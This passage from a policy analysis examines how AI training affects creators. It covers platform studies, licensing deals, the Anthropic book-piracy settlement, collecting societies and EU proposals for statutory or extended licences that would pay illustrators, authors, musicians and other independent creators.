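Resentment clearly played a part on DeviantArt. Artists protested when the platform included everyone's pictures in the training data by default, and they kept objecting after it reversed the default two days later. Lin found no evidence that AI pictures had drawn attention away from human artists. Citing the early version of the study by Huang and colleagues, Lin also reports that the fall on Lofter persisted even after the platform removed its generator. Artists' loss of trust in the platform might explain this better than a loss of sales.

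On Pixiv, competition seems to matter more. Kim and colleagues found that illustrations received fewer bookmarks after the generator came out. Artists who drew characters that AI users also favoured, such as Pokémon characters, cut their uploads the most. The more exposed illustrators avoided tags popular with AI users and drew a wider range of characters. Comic artists, who need a consistent style from panel to panel, were better protected. Goldberg and Lam also found that AI pictures mainly pushed out lower-quality work made without AI, and that buyers gained more variety.

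The Unsplash results suggest that money motivated the photographers, but they do not prove it. Professional photographers reacted more strongly than casual ones. Photographers in the dataset were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that keeps pictures out of AI training. Because the service offers both income and protection, and nobody asked the photographers why they joined, it is unclear which they wanted.

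Graffiti Kingdom raised activity by banning AI art, without paying anyone. However, Fu (2026), summarising the same research, says the increase held "at least in the short term". Some creators may therefore respond as readily to a platform that supports them as to a fee. A statutory licence would pay creators but remove their right to refuse, which could worsen their resentment.

All these studies concern pictures, and novelists or composers may behave differently. Outside the visual arts, activity on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow fell markedly after ChatGPT appeared, but people may simply have asked the chatbot instead. Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, offers a more hopeful theory for such forums. In his model, people contribute because they value a shared resource. Once AI supplies similar contributions, people have more reason to make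 those that take greater effort, and overall quality rises. This might describe volunteers who answer programming questions, but it fits less well for illustrators who live on commissions, because they also need an income.

### Would payment bring the work back?

No study in this group paid creators for training and then counted their new works. The case for a royalty rests on older research about artists' pay. Peukert cites 1996 work by the economist Ruth Towse, which found that artists spend more time on their art when they expect to earn more. The Italian operas that followed Napoleon's copyright law also support the case. Some research finds that payment weakens people's own motivation, but most of it concerns volunteering, civic duty and blood donation. Artists also have other motives, such as self-expression and status, so some would carry on without payment.

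This evidence makes it likely that a substantial rise in income would lead to more art. It is much weaker evidence that a small annual payment from a collecting society would do the same. A composer under Napoleon's law could earn more by writing another successful opera, but an illustrator who receives the same lump sum whether or not she draws anything new has no such incentive. She might still draw more if the payment let her work fewer hours in another job, but a few euros would be too little for that.

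A trial on a large platform could settle much of this. The platform would pay a random third of its illustrators for the use of their work in AI training, let another third opt out without offering them payment, and change nothing for the rest. Counting the new works from each group, on the platform and elsewhere, would show whether payment or control has more effect on how much illustrators produce.

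## What negotiated licences have delivered

Parliament prefers voluntary licences, on the assumption that AI companies will buy them. AI companies have been buying licences since 2023, mostly from large companies that control thousands or millions of works. Independent creators have so far received very little from licences, although some self-published authors are receiving substantial sums from a lawsuit.

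### Who has signed

The British Film Institute counted 79 licensing deals for AI training worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025, according to Screen Global Production's *BFI outlines nine recommendations for UK screen sector in era of AI* (2025). Later counts differ because they cover different industries. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) lists 91 publicly known deals from January 2023 to June 2026, and Logue's *AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (2026) also lists more than 90. A report for the BPI, the British record industry's trade body, found 274 commercial AI licences across the creative industries by early 2026, according to Interspace Music's *BPI Report Counts 274 AI Licensing Deals Across Creative Industries*. Independent music companies had taken only a limited part in this licensing.

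Many other deals are secret. A former Meta dealmaker quoted by Media and the Machine guesses there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one, which would mean between 4,550 and 9,100 more. But the number of deals is a poor guide to how many creators they cover. By February 2025, Brown had confirmed 100 deals between technology companies and publishers, involving about 704 news brands (*Platforms and Publishers*). One contract with a stock-photo agency can cover the work of thousands of photographers.

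Most of the public deals are with news publishers. Of the 52 deals examined in Neudata's *Feeding the machines*, 40 were with news and magazine publishers, three with academic publishers and two with platforms for users' own content. The other seven were for pictures and video, all with the stock agency Shutterstock. According to Neudata, this is because publishers own the rights to what they print, so an AI company has only one party to negotiate with. The buyers have also become more varied. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon signed deals with publishers in the second half of 2025, according to Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*.

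The largest known publisher deal is between News Corp and OpenAI. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) puts it at more than $250m over five years, but warns that both parties have confirmed the terms of very few deals. The public knows even less about how much publishers pass on to writers. According to CJR, the American journalism review, there is no consensus on how to make sure journalists share in the money. Scholarly publishers expect a substantial rise in revenue, according to the research organisation Ithaka S+R, but the money goes to the publishers, and what academics receive depends on their contracts.

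In late 2024 HarperCollins asked some of its authors to let an AI company train on their books for three years. Authors who agreed would get $2,500 per book, half of the $5,000 fee. They could refuse but not negotiate the price. Self-published authors had no publisher to bring them the offer.

Reema Selhi, of the British artists' collecting society DACS, told a committee of the UK Parliament that "many rights holders are not benefiting from those agreements". She blamed AI companies' belief that they do not need permission. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for licensed training data, told the same committee that rightsholders were keen to sell and that nothing technical prevented it. The two accounts are compatible, because large rightsholders can get deals by virtue of being able to sue or offer material that is not on the open web, and most artists can do neither.

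### The Anthropic settlement

The largest known payment to authors comes from the settlement of a piracy lawsuit. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of downloading more than seven million books from pirate libraries. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn, and the court gave its final approval on 20 July 2026.

The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the books as used to train Claude. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) records Anthropic's statement that neither of the two pirate collections was in the training data for any of its commercially released language models. Under the settlement, authors give up their claims over past copying, and Anthropic must destroy the pirated files.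 Anthropic receives no licence for future use, and authors can still sue over what its models produce.

The payment of about $3,000 per book therefore settled a piracy claim and is a poor guide to what a training licence is worth. It also reflects American law, which sets minimum damages of $750 per work for ordinary infringement and allows up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. EU law has no comparable scale of damages, so a European author who threatens to sue has less leverage.

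To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, the ASIN. It also needed a US Copyright Office registration made within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. The final list has 482,460 works, about 7% of the number Anthropic downloaded, though the pirate collections probably contained many duplicates.

These conditions exclude most European books. Copyright in Europe does not depend on registration, so an author who publishes only in Italy has little reason to register in the United States. Several Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to widen the list. The judge refused because people outside the settlement have no standing to object to it. They keep their claims but would have to sue separately. Some American authors were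 also excluded. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes one whose publisher had failed to register three of her books.

Self-published authors who had registered did best. Writer Beware puts the payment for each claimed work at about $3,127 after legal fees and other costs. An author who owns all the rights keeps the whole sum. Most authors with a current publishing contract split it equally with the publisher and get about $1,564. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, so its half could come to about $21m.

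Participation was unusually high. The administrator sent notices to 594,945 possible claimants, using data from publishers, authors' organisations, Amazon and the US Copyright Office. By April 2026 authors and publishers had claimed 91.3% of the listed works, whereas Writer Beware cites estimates that fewer than 10% of eligible people take part in a typical class action. Publishers helped raise the share of works claimed, since one company can claim thousands of titles. Only 350 rightsholders, with 1,802 works between them, validly withdrew in time.

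Even this campaign did not reach everyone. The Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel said she could not understand the notice and had not received a Spanish translation. She heard about the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline for withdrawing. The court let her withdraw late, partly because she had suffered a stroke.

Payments from the Anthropic copyright settlement have begun. *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (Hershberger, 2026) reported in September that the first money should arrive between 1 and 15 November, but the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website later moved this to the week of 23 November. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports a first instalment of $2,203.56 per work, about 70% of the total, for nearly 450,000 works. Payments are delayed for works whose owners disagree about their shares.

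The remaining 30% depends on Anthropic's last payment into the fund. That $450m became due within 30 days when the company went public in November, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). Two law firms have appealed, but only over the lawyers' fees, according to *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (Mealey's, 2026). Writer Beware reports a later appeal by an author who objects to the exclusion of unregistered books, among other things.

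Self-published authors benefited from negotiation here because lawyers bargained for everyone on the list at once, and because the threat of damages made each book worth thousands of dollars. An illustrator trying to license a few hundred drawings has neither advantage.

### Why small deals fail

The settlement gives some idea of what it costs to deal with individual rightsholders. Its administrator expected to spend about $15m, or $31 per listed work, on finding owners, notifying them and handling their claims. This is low because the administrator had a copyright register to work from and did not have to negotiate prices. The class lawyers' fees add $210 per work.

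Suppose an AI company wants to license as many pictures as LAION's dataset contains, 5.85 billion, and pays the same for each. A contract with one creator costs either $31, as in the settlement, or $200, which would pay for a few hours of staff time. The number of pictures a creator needs before the fee covers the cost of the contract is

n = c × N / B

where c is the cost of the contract, N the number of pictures in the dataset and B the company's total budget for them. The budgets in the table are assumptions, chosen to span a wide range.

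| Budget for all pictures | Fee per picture | Fee for 300 drawings | Pictures needed to cover a $31 contract | Pictures needed to cover a $200 contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | 1.7 cents | $5 | 1,814 | 11,700 |
| $1bn | 17 cents | $51 | 182 | 1,170 |
| $10bn | $1.71 | $513 | 19 | 117 |

If the company had a budget of $1bn, an illustrator would earn $51 for 300 drawings. That would cover a $31 contract, but a $200 contract would cost about four times the illustrator's payment. If every creator had 300 pictures in the dataset, the company would need 19.5 million contracts, which would cost about $605m at $31 each and $3.9bn at $200 each. By contrast, News Corp's deal would have been worth making even with $1m in legal fees, which is 0.4% of the reported price.

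An equal fee for every picture probably pays the illustrator more than she could negotiate herself. A company deciding whether to license her 300 drawings would compare its model with and without them, and would be unlikely to notice a difference. She could ask for more if she had something scarce, such as thousands of accurately labelled drawings of insects.

Technology could make contracts much cheaper. CJR lists ProRata.ai, TollBit and Snowflake among the companies building content marketplaces, where sellers could accept standard terms online. The UK is testing a public version, the Creative Content Exchange. The exchange's backers hope that a successful pilot could also give individuals access to the market, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. If a contract cost $1 and the budget were $1bn, an illustrator would need only six pictures to make the contract worthwhile.

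Her 300 drawings would still earn only $51, less the marketplace's commission. Cheap contracts would make small deals possible but not lucrative. The marketplace would also have to check that sellers own what they upload.

### What collecting societies have achieved

A collecting society lets an AI developer sign one licence instead of millions of separate contracts. The Kluwer Copyright Blog reports that three such societies have announced licences for AI. STIM, the Swedish society for music authors, launched what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music in September 2025. The Copyright Clearance Center offers an AI licence in the United States, and the UK's Copyright Licensing Agency has announced a licence for training generative AI on text.

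In Germany, GEMA proposed a licence in 2024 under which music AI providers would pay 30% of their net revenue. According to the Kluwer post, a Munich court found in GEMA's case against OpenAI that a model's memorisation of protected works can infringe copyright. Such rulings may give AI companies more reason to negotiate than the licence terms do.

Take-up has been slow. The Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025) summarises what twenty member states knew about AI licensing by the autumn of 2025. Half knew of no AI licence in their country. The others reported agreements or early talks, mostly in music and the press. Three said that collecting societies had signed or were about to sign collective licences for music. Four described the existing licences as individual contracts, and only one described its licences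 as collective, with some organisations taking part voluntarily.

The Kluwer post quotes the Council's finding that collective licensing for AI training "remains rare in the EU". Collecting societies have since had another year to sell licences, but public figures on sales and on payments to members are still hard to find. It is therefore unclear whether a songwriter who gave STIM a mandate in 2025 has earned a meaningful amount from it.

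The societies say the problem is a lack of buyers. In one member state, they jointly reserved their members' rights under Article 4 and received no reply from any AI company. In others, societies were willing to negotiate, but companies either never approached them or turned them down. Several governments told the Council of the European Union that AI companies are unwilling to negotiate. These accounts mostly reflect the rightsholders' side. A company might also decline a licence because a society's catalogue is incomplete, since it would pay and still face claims from rightsholders outside the catalogue.

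Press publishers have had longer to test whether a legal right leads to deals. Article 15 of the 2019 Directive gives them a right to control how online services use their articles. One service has signed agreements covering more than 5,000 publications in 24 member states. Other services have barely engaged, and eight governments knew of no agreements. Publishers complained that services withhold the data they need to calculate a fair price. Five governments wanted specific protection for smaller publishers, which suggests that a right to refuse does not guarantee these publishers much bargaining power.

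The EU could put more pressure on AI companies to negotiate, but member states disagree about how. Thirteen of the twenty either opposed an obligation to conclude licences or had no position on it, and nine either opposed arbitration or had no position on it. Supporters of arbitration thought it could break deadlocks over prices. One government's system for press articles goes further. Its culture ministry sets the payment if the two sides cannot agree, and either side can challenge the decision in court. The more often a ministry had to step in, the closer such a system would come to a statutory licence with an official rate.

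### Who joins, and who does nothing

Even a society that found buyers could license only its members' works, and the Kluwer post points out that small and independent creators often lack the knowledge or time to join. This gap could be large, as figures from a study of LAION's image data suggest that about 7 in 10,000 rightsholders opt in to AI training and about 2 in 100 opt out.

Of 10,000 rightsholders, an opt-in system would cover seven and an opt-out system would cover 9,800, because nearly everyone does nothing. Their silence is weak evidence of what they want, since many people whose pictures are in the LAION dataset have probably never heard of it.

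These rates are far below those in Peukert's simulation, where practically every creator joins once the royalty is high enough. Both could be right, because participation depends on how much creators are offered. In the Anthropic settlement, owners claimed nine in ten works after receiving written notice and an offer of about $3,000 a book. An offer of $51 would attract fewer people and would not justify spending $31 to find each of them.

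### Extending a licence to non-members

An extended collective licence, which Article 12 of the 2019 Directive allows, also covers rightsholders who are not members of the collecting society, unless they withdraw. If 2% of rightsholders in a field withdrew, an AI company would get permission to use the works of the other 98% with one contract. This is the only form of negotiation likely to include an illustrator who never joins a collecting society.

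The Nordic countries have used extended licences since the 1960s, at first for broadcasting and later for uses such as photocopying in schools. Broadcasters could not legally play music without permission or clear every song separately, so they had good reason to sign with a collecting society that could license nearly all of it. An AI company in the EU has less reason to sign, because it would have to pay for much of what Article 4 lets it use for free.

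One government told the Council that the scope of extended licences for AI will be clear only once lawmakers or courts have settled what Article 4 covers. The licences are also limited by territory, so a company with a Danish licence would need separate permission for copies it makes in Germany.

Most governments that answered the question were positive about extended licences, provided they were voluntary and specific to a sector. One reported that rightsholders strongly preferred extended or even mandatory licences for large-scale AI training. Another said nearly all of its rightsholders were opposed. Four said collecting societies supported the idea, while other rightsholders, large and small, disagreed about it. The main objection was that creators who did not want to take part would have to opt out. Large AI companies were also reluctant.

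A large rightsholder that can negotiate for itself gains little from an extended licence and may fear that the society's tariff will undercut its own price. An independent creator's objection is more a matter of principle. She might hate that a society she has never joined can license her drawings, yet have no other prospect of being paid for them.

In one member state, a collecting society was authorised to grant extended licences for news articles, but the culture ministry, which had to approve its tariffs, rejected the tariffs. Several publishers then withdrew, and the society gave up its authorisation. A society that loses its largest members may no longer be representative enough to license anyone else's work, so a few big companies can leave independent creators without a licence by withdrawing.

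In November 2024, Spain's culture ministry published a draft decree to introduce extended licences for AI. It would have let collecting societies license works for training general-purpose models, including works by non-members. Creators could have opted out, which a statutory licence would not allow. Many creators' groups objected to societies licensing their work without asking them first, and the ministry withdrew the draft in January 2025. Spain is probably the member state that told the Council it had dropped a proposal on extended licensing for lack of support.

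## Which independent creators would be covered

A statutory licence would formally cover every creator whose work falls within its scope, including those who have not joined a collecting society or heard of the licence. Peukert sees an advantage in letting AI companies use works without first identifying the rightsholders. Somebody would still have to identify them before paying them, and an illustrator's drawings are much harder to trace than a publisher's catalogue.

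An independent creator would receive money only if three conditions hold. An AI company must use her work under the licence, rather than illegally or under a private contract. She must still hold the claim to payment, which a client, platform or label may have acquired. Whoever distributes the money must be able to find her and match her to her work. A freelance illustrator outside any collecting society usually has a good claim for the drawings on her website, but no society has her bank details or a list of her drawings.

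### Works outside the licence

Lucchi's model clause covers works the developer has lawful access to, while Open Future's plan covers publicly available content. An illustrator's open portfolio and a blogger's posts fit both. A self-published novel sold only through an online shop fits Lucchi's clause if the developer buys a copy. Under Open Future's plan, the shop would probably count as an access control, so the novelist would have to license the book herself.

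Some companies have taken books from pirate libraries. The European Parliament's resolution states that lawful access excludes pirated and infringing copies, so this use would fall outside the licence. A novelist whose book was taken this way could sue and might get more than the licence fee, but she would need proof and a lawyer.

Under the same rule, the licence would cover copying a drawing from the illustrator's own site but perhaps not copying an identical file from a stranger's unauthorised post. A charge on revenue avoids this problem because the company owes the same amount whichever copy it used.

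A stock platform may already have a contract to sell a photographer's pictures to an AI company for training. That company uses the pictures under the contract, and the photographer receives whatever the platform's terms provide. The statutory licence would matter for other AI companies, which could copy the previews on the platform's public pages.

Free use for research creates another gap in coverage. The Hamburg courts treated LAION's picture dataset as scientific research, and developers later trained commercial image generators on it. If research stays free, a work can pass from a research dataset into a commercial product without anyone owing the photographer a fee at the time of copying. Peukert would keep non-commercial research free but add a "reach-through levy" on products developed from it, so the photographer's claim would arise when the product starts to earn money.

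A licence limited to copying inside the EU would not cover European creators whose works a company copied elsewhere, for example in Texas. The European Parliament wants EU copyright law to apply to every generative model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. A charge on EU sales would cover these creators without that change in the law.

### Creators who have signed away their rights

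A freelance translator may sell a publisher all rights in a translation for a lump sum. When an AI company later pays to train on the book, the publisher collects the money as owner. Articles 18 and 19 of the 2019 Directive are supposed to help the translator by entitling authors to fair pay and to information about what their work earns. European Pirates' *Consultation Feedback on CDSM* (2026), a submission from the European Pirate Party, calls both rights largely unenforceable because authors cannot check whether their pay is fair. AI licences would make checking harder still, because if a publisher receives one fee for 5,000 titles, nobody can easily say how much of it one translation earned.

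Belgium has tried a more direct method for online platforms and streaming services. A law of June 2022 gives authors and performers a right to payment that they keep even after transferring their other rights. They cannot waive or transfer it, and a collecting society claims the money directly from the platform. Companies including Google, Spotify, Meta and the three major record groups are contesting parts of the law.

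An equivalent for AI training would pay the translator even though the publisher owns the copyright. It might also be compatible with EU law. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), the Advocate General concluded on 19 November that a country may, in principle, separate the right to authorise a use from the right to be paid for it. He attached several conditions, and the judges have yet to rule.

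The law must prevent double payment for the same use. Suppose an AI company has paid a publisher €100 to train on a translated novel, and half is reserved for the translator. If she could claim another €50 from the company, it would pay €150. To keep the total at €100, her €50 has to come out of the publisher's money, either directly or through a lower licence fee.

This makes opposition from publishers and labels easy to understand. IMPALA's *Performer remuneration in the digital age* (2026), a paper from the association of European independent music companies, argues that a new right for performers would undermine revenue and is unnecessary because contracts with labels already cover the rights. But such a contract may prevent a session musician who played for a flat fee from receiving any payment for AI use. IMPALA's concern about revenue is more persuasive for a small label that needs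 the income to recover what it spent on an unknown band. A musician who releases her own recordings is unaffected, since she holds both the performer's and the producer's rights.

The Advocate General also thinks that a video platform should owe the Belgian payment only for works it has permission to show, because it must block the others. If an AI law followed the same rule, the translator would have no claim to the fee when a company trained on a pirated copy. The publisher, which owns the rights, could sue, but the translator would depend on the publisher to share any damages.

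The Advocate General considers the Belgian right contrary to the freedom to provide services insofar as it prevents companies from buying one licence for several countries. A reserved share for AI training would therefore work better as an EU-wide rule than as 27 national ones. The rule would also have to state whether it applies to contracts that authors have already signed. If it covered only new contracts, a translator with thirty published books would receive nothing for them.

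### Creators who use open licences

A programmer who publishes code under an open licence keeps her copyright, so she appears to have a claim. But the AI company may argue that her licence already allows the copying, so it does not need the statutory one. Many open licences require users to name the author or to share adaptations on the same terms. Whether a company that trains on the code has met those conditions is open to dispute.

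If the claim to payment is unwaivable, the company would owe a fee even for code the programmer wanted to give away. In the Advocate General's opinion on the Belgian law, rightsholders must remain able to allow a use free of charge, and an unwaivable claim seems to conflict with that. Creative Commons would avoid the conflict by having no individual claims. This suits a Wikipedia editor who wants the encyclopedia to have money, but not a writer who put an essay under an open licence for human readers and never thought about AI.

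Lawmakers could let writers choose whether to register and collect their share, with the shares of people who never register going to open projects. Open Future's plan would do part of this by giving creators an individual claim and open projects a fixed share of the fund. Programmers would still need an organisation to collect for them, because the established collecting societies developed around music, texts, pictures and film. Lucchi's proposed sector fund or national registry could fill that role.

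### Creators outside the EU

AI models sold in Europe are trained on works from all over the world, so the rules for an EU licence must specify whether a Brazilian illustrator receives the same as a Spanish one. Copyright treaties generally require national treatment, which means that a country gives foreign creators the same rights it gives its own. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, points out that the treaties allow exceptions only in special cases.

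The United States does not make radio stations pay performers, so European musicians earn nothing when American stations play their records. A treaty on performers' rights lets other countries refuse to pay American performers in return, a practice called material reciprocity. Ireland adopted it, and the performers' society RAAP challenged the exclusion of American performers in a dispute with the Irish record producers' society.

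In September 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for the performers. The EU directive on this payment refers to "performers" without mentioning nationality, and the Court held that member states could not add a nationality requirement. Only the EU legislature can limit the right, and it must do so clearly and precisely. The Court also held that record producers must share the payment with the performers.

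The European Copyright Society criticises the Court's reasoning, because the Court could have read the directive as protecting only the performers the treaty obliges the EU to protect. It still expects the ruling to have wider effects. It reads the ruling to mean that member states can apply reciprocity to a right harmonised by EU law only if EU law expressly permits it. On that reading, if a directive gave "authors" a claim to payment for AI training and did not mention nationality, France could not refuse to pay a Brazilian author.

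Equal treatment of foreign creators costs European creators money when the total is fixed. Suppose a collecting society divides €100m according to use, and Europeans made a quarter of the training material. It would send €75m abroad, and European creators would receive nothing in return from countries without a similar licence. The dispute over radio royalties is about the same imbalance. SoundExchange (2026), which collects digital performance royalties in the United States, and twelve other music organisations told the US trade representative in July that reciprocity would threaten nearly $300m a year in payments from Europe. They say 21 member states already treat American artists equally.

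Other countries have changed their rules reluctantly. IMPALA's *European performance income & US repertoire* reports that Sweden announced a temporary change in October 2024, though its justice minister warned that Swedish rightsholders could lose revenue. Ireland announced its own change in April 2026. Independent musicians are on both sides of this argument, since the American letter's signatories include the independent labels' association and the Future of Music Coalition.

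The European Commission is now asking whether the EU should act. Its questionnaire has a section on the use of sound recordings by nationals of non-EU countries, separate from the sections on AI. A rule limited to radio and similar uses would not affect AI payments.

Some governments want a broader reciprocity rule. The Government of Sweden's *Joint letter regarding the need for a legislative proposal* asks the Commission for rules on reciprocity in copyright as well as in the rights of performers and producers. Such rules could decide whether an American novelist shares in an AI fund. But excluding a novelist would probably be harder to justify than excluding an American session musician, because the treaty exception that started the RAAP dispute concerns performers and producers, not authors. European Pirates want the Commission to publish a full analysis of whether reciprocity is compatible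 with TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property.

Foreign creators may have the same rights as European ones and still not receive the same payment. A Brazilian illustrator could collect most easily if she belonged to a Brazilian collecting society that had an agreement with a European one. A creator who belongs to neither society would have to find out about a foreign fund and register in a foreign language, as some authors in the Anthropic settlement had to.

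### Why small creators cannot show that a company used their work

A scheme that pays according to use has to establish whose works a company trained on. The public training-data summaries required by the AI Act will rarely show this for a small creator, because under the European Commission's template companies have to list only the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

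| Domains scraped | A large company names | A small or medium-sized company names |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 1 million | 1,000 |

A smaller company that scraped 10 million domains would name only 1,000 of them, and an illustrator's site with 300 drawings would probably not be included. Even if her domain were listed, the illustrator would not know which of her drawings the company had kept after filtering.

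She could instead test the model. According to research Peukert cites, extracting the first Harry Potter book from a language model would take at least 17 minutes, about $30 and considerable technical skill. An obscure self-published novel would probably be much harder to extract, because that book is among the most copied and quoted in the world. Another study he cites found that language models answer questions about copyrighted books better when those books were in their training data. This difference appears across many books, but it cannot prove that a company used a particular novel.

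Automatic matching works well where the copies are visible. YouTube's Content ID compares uploaded videos with reference files from rightsholders, who can then block a video or take a share of its advertising revenue. By 2021 it had handled hundreds of millions of claims, according to Peukert, and rightsholders took the money in more than 90% of them. An AI company's training data are private, so the company would have to run the matching software on its own files and report the results. The fingerprint register that the Commission is studying is meant for opt-outs, but it could also supply the reference files for matches that trigger a payment.

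An illustrator would still have to register every drawing. The European Parliament's idea that the EUIPO could notify rightsholders has the same problem, because copyright arises without registration and the EUIPO therefore has no list of who made what. Large datasets also lack reliable information about licences, and a file often loses its maker's name as people repost it.

A scheme could pay creators for published work without requiring proof that it was used in training. A blogger would then need to show only that she wrote the posts and when they appeared. She would still have to come forward, as under the Indian proposal that Bot Populi describes, which would pay registered rightsholders. Novelists would have an advantage because an ISBN or ASIN identifies each book, while drawings and blog posts have no equivalent number.

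The table shows how each kind of creator would fare and which decision by lawmakers would make the most difference.

| Creator | Does the licence cover the use? | Who holds the claim? | Could a society find and pay her? | Decisive design choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance illustrator outside any society | Yes, for drawings on an open website | She does, unless a client bought all rights | Only if she registers | Whether non-members can claim easily |
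| Photographer on a stock platform | Only for uses outside the platform's own AI deals | She or the platform, depending on its terms | Yes, if the platform shares its records | Whether she can transfer the claim |
| Self-published novelist | Only if it extends to books on sale | She does | Fairly easily, by ISBN or ASIN | Open web only, or all lawful access |
| Blogger | Yes | She does | With difficulty, above all under a pseudonym | Payment for publication or for proven use |
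| Session musician | Yes, for recordings openly available online | Often the label | Yes, if the recording's credits name her | An unwaivable share for performers |
| Journalist or translator who assigned all rights | Yes for open articles, and for books as with the novelist | The publisher | Yes, from the publisher's records | An unwaivable share for authors that includes old contracts |
| Programmer or writer using open licences | Yes, unless the open licence already allows training | She does | Writers through a society, programmers perhaps through a new registry | Whether an open licence gives up payment |
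| Creator outside the EU | Yes, on the same terms as Europeans | Depends on her contracts | Mainly through a society at home | Equal treatment or reciprocity |

Illustrators and bloggers mostly need a simple way to register. Session musicians and translators need a change in who owns the claim, because easier registration will not help them if the law directs payment to the label or publisher. A single reform is therefore unlikely to help all eight groups.

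### Old works and new ones

Peukert and Parliament disagree about which works deserve payment, and they also use different dates to distinguish between works. Peukert uses the date the creator made the work, while Parliament uses the date the company used it. If a company trained on an illustrator's 2015 drawing in 2024 and did so again in 2028, Peukert would treat it as an old work both times, but Parliament would consider the date of each use.

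| Work and use | Peukert | Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 drawing, training in 2024 | No economic case for payment | The Commission should look for a way to pay |
| 2015 drawing, training in 2028 | No economic case for payment | The illustrator can refuse or negotiate a fee |
| 2028 drawing, training in 2029 | Payment at the official rate | The illustrator can refuse or negotiate a fee |

Lucchi's proposal would require payment for the 2015 drawing in 2028, because it covers retraining as well as first use. Under Open Future's plan, the company would owe money for as long as it sold access to its models in the EU, however old the works were.

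The European Parliament's request on past use applies only to providers of general-purpose AI where no licensing market yet exists, and only until the reforms Parliament wants are in place. Parliament also insists that a new licence does not make up for earlier unauthorised use. An illustrator who signs a licence in 2028 should therefore keep any claim she has over unauthorised use in 2024.

A creator whose open website an AI company copied for training in 2024 may have no infringement claim. If Article 4 covers training, as Szpunar concludes, the copying was lawful unless she had validly opted out. Payment for it would then be a new charge on a use the law allowed at the time, rather than compensation for infringement. AI companies would oppose this much more strongly than a fee for future training.

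The cut-off date for covered works determines which generation benefits. Copyright lasts for 70 years after the creator's death, so payment for existing works would go partly to heirs and to people who have stopped working. A retired photographer with 40,000 pictures online would do well under such a licence, but would get nothing if it paid only for new works. A beginner would then still earn something from the first upload.

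The division may not be so sharp. Peukert mentions that creators may live on the income from earlier works while they make the next one. A novelist with ten older books could use the payments for those books to take six months off from other work and write the eleventh. Peukert's model does not include this effect, and nobody has measured how large it would be for AI payments. It is probably small for someone who receives a few euros a year, but it could matter for someone with a long backlist.

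Paying only for new works would also require reliable dates. A published novel has a reliable date, but an illustrator can upload an old drawing again, and a blogger can revise a post from 2019 and change its date. Collecting societies would have to check the dates, which could cost more than the payment. Paying for every work used after the law takes effect would be easier to administer, but it would mean paying for existing works, which Peukert wants to avoid.

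### Works made partly with AI

Someone who types a short prompt and posts the resulting picture would usually have no claim. The European Parliament wants fully AI-generated content to remain unprotected if it does not meet the usual test for copyright. The test is whether the work reflects the author's own intellectual creation and that creation can be identified precisely enough.

Many works combine human and AI-generated material. An illustrator might draw the figures herself and generate the background, and a novelist might write every chapter but let a chatbot suggest the plot. Both own what they contributed, and a collecting society would have to decide whether to pay for the whole work or only the human part. Paying for the whole work is simpler, but it favours people who use AI to produce more, like the DeviantArt artists who published over 50% more works after adopting it.

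A fund that paid per upload might reward the material AI companies have least use for, which is a particular problem if the aim is fresh human data. Capping the number of paid works per person would limit this without anyone having to inspect the pictures.

According to the European Commission, the AI Act requires AI providers to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. A society could use these marks to sort uploads. But a mark would show only that someone used AI, not how much of a picture the illustrator drew, and an illustrator who used AI to sharpen a scan should not lose her payment for it. A society would therefore have to let creators explain how they made a work, and someone would have to read the explanations.

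### Creators who want to be left out

Payment does not address the concerns of creators who object to AI training. Under a statutory licence without an opt-out, they could protect their work only by keeping it where crawlers cannot lawfully reach it, so those whose work has to be public would have the least control. An illustrator would lose clients by hiding her portfolio, and a programmer cannot hide open-source code without defeating its purpose. A novelist who sells through a shop already keeps her work out of reach, at least under a scheme limited to the open web.

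An unwaivable claim does not help them either. They could leave the money uncollected, but the company would still use their work, and their share would presumably go to other creators.

One compromise is to let creators opt out and give up the payment. The German government's reported plan would similarly pay creators who release their works for training and leave the others to negotiate. Such a scheme would resemble an extended collective licence with an official price, and would no longer strictly be a statutory licence.

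Peukert objects that opt-outs would bias the training data, and he cites evidence that a small number of rightsholders, such as stock-photo websites, made most of the opt-outs in existing tools. When a platform opts out all its pictures, even photographers who want the licence payment lose it. Lawmakers could reserve the opt-out for the person who made the work. That would let each photographer choose and prevent a few large platforms from withdrawing millions of pictures at once, although publishers and labels would object to losing control over works they own.

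Peukert's model suggests that a small number of refusals would not undermine the case for his licence. The difference between his results for an exception with and without an opt-out implies that creators withdraw about 1.3% of works. If they withdrew the same share from the statutory licence, its total welfare would fall from $98.8bn to about $91bn, still more than the licensing market's $84.6bn. If they withdrew 2%, it would fall to about $88bn, roughly level with the licensing market after correcting for the administrative costs that the study appears to subtract twice.

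The losses are this steep because the model assumes that each missing 1% of works makes AI almost 3% less valuable. That is hard to believe when the missing works are by a few illustrators and billions of other pictures remain. It is more plausible for a language such as Maltese, where one large publisher could remove much of the available modern text by refusing.

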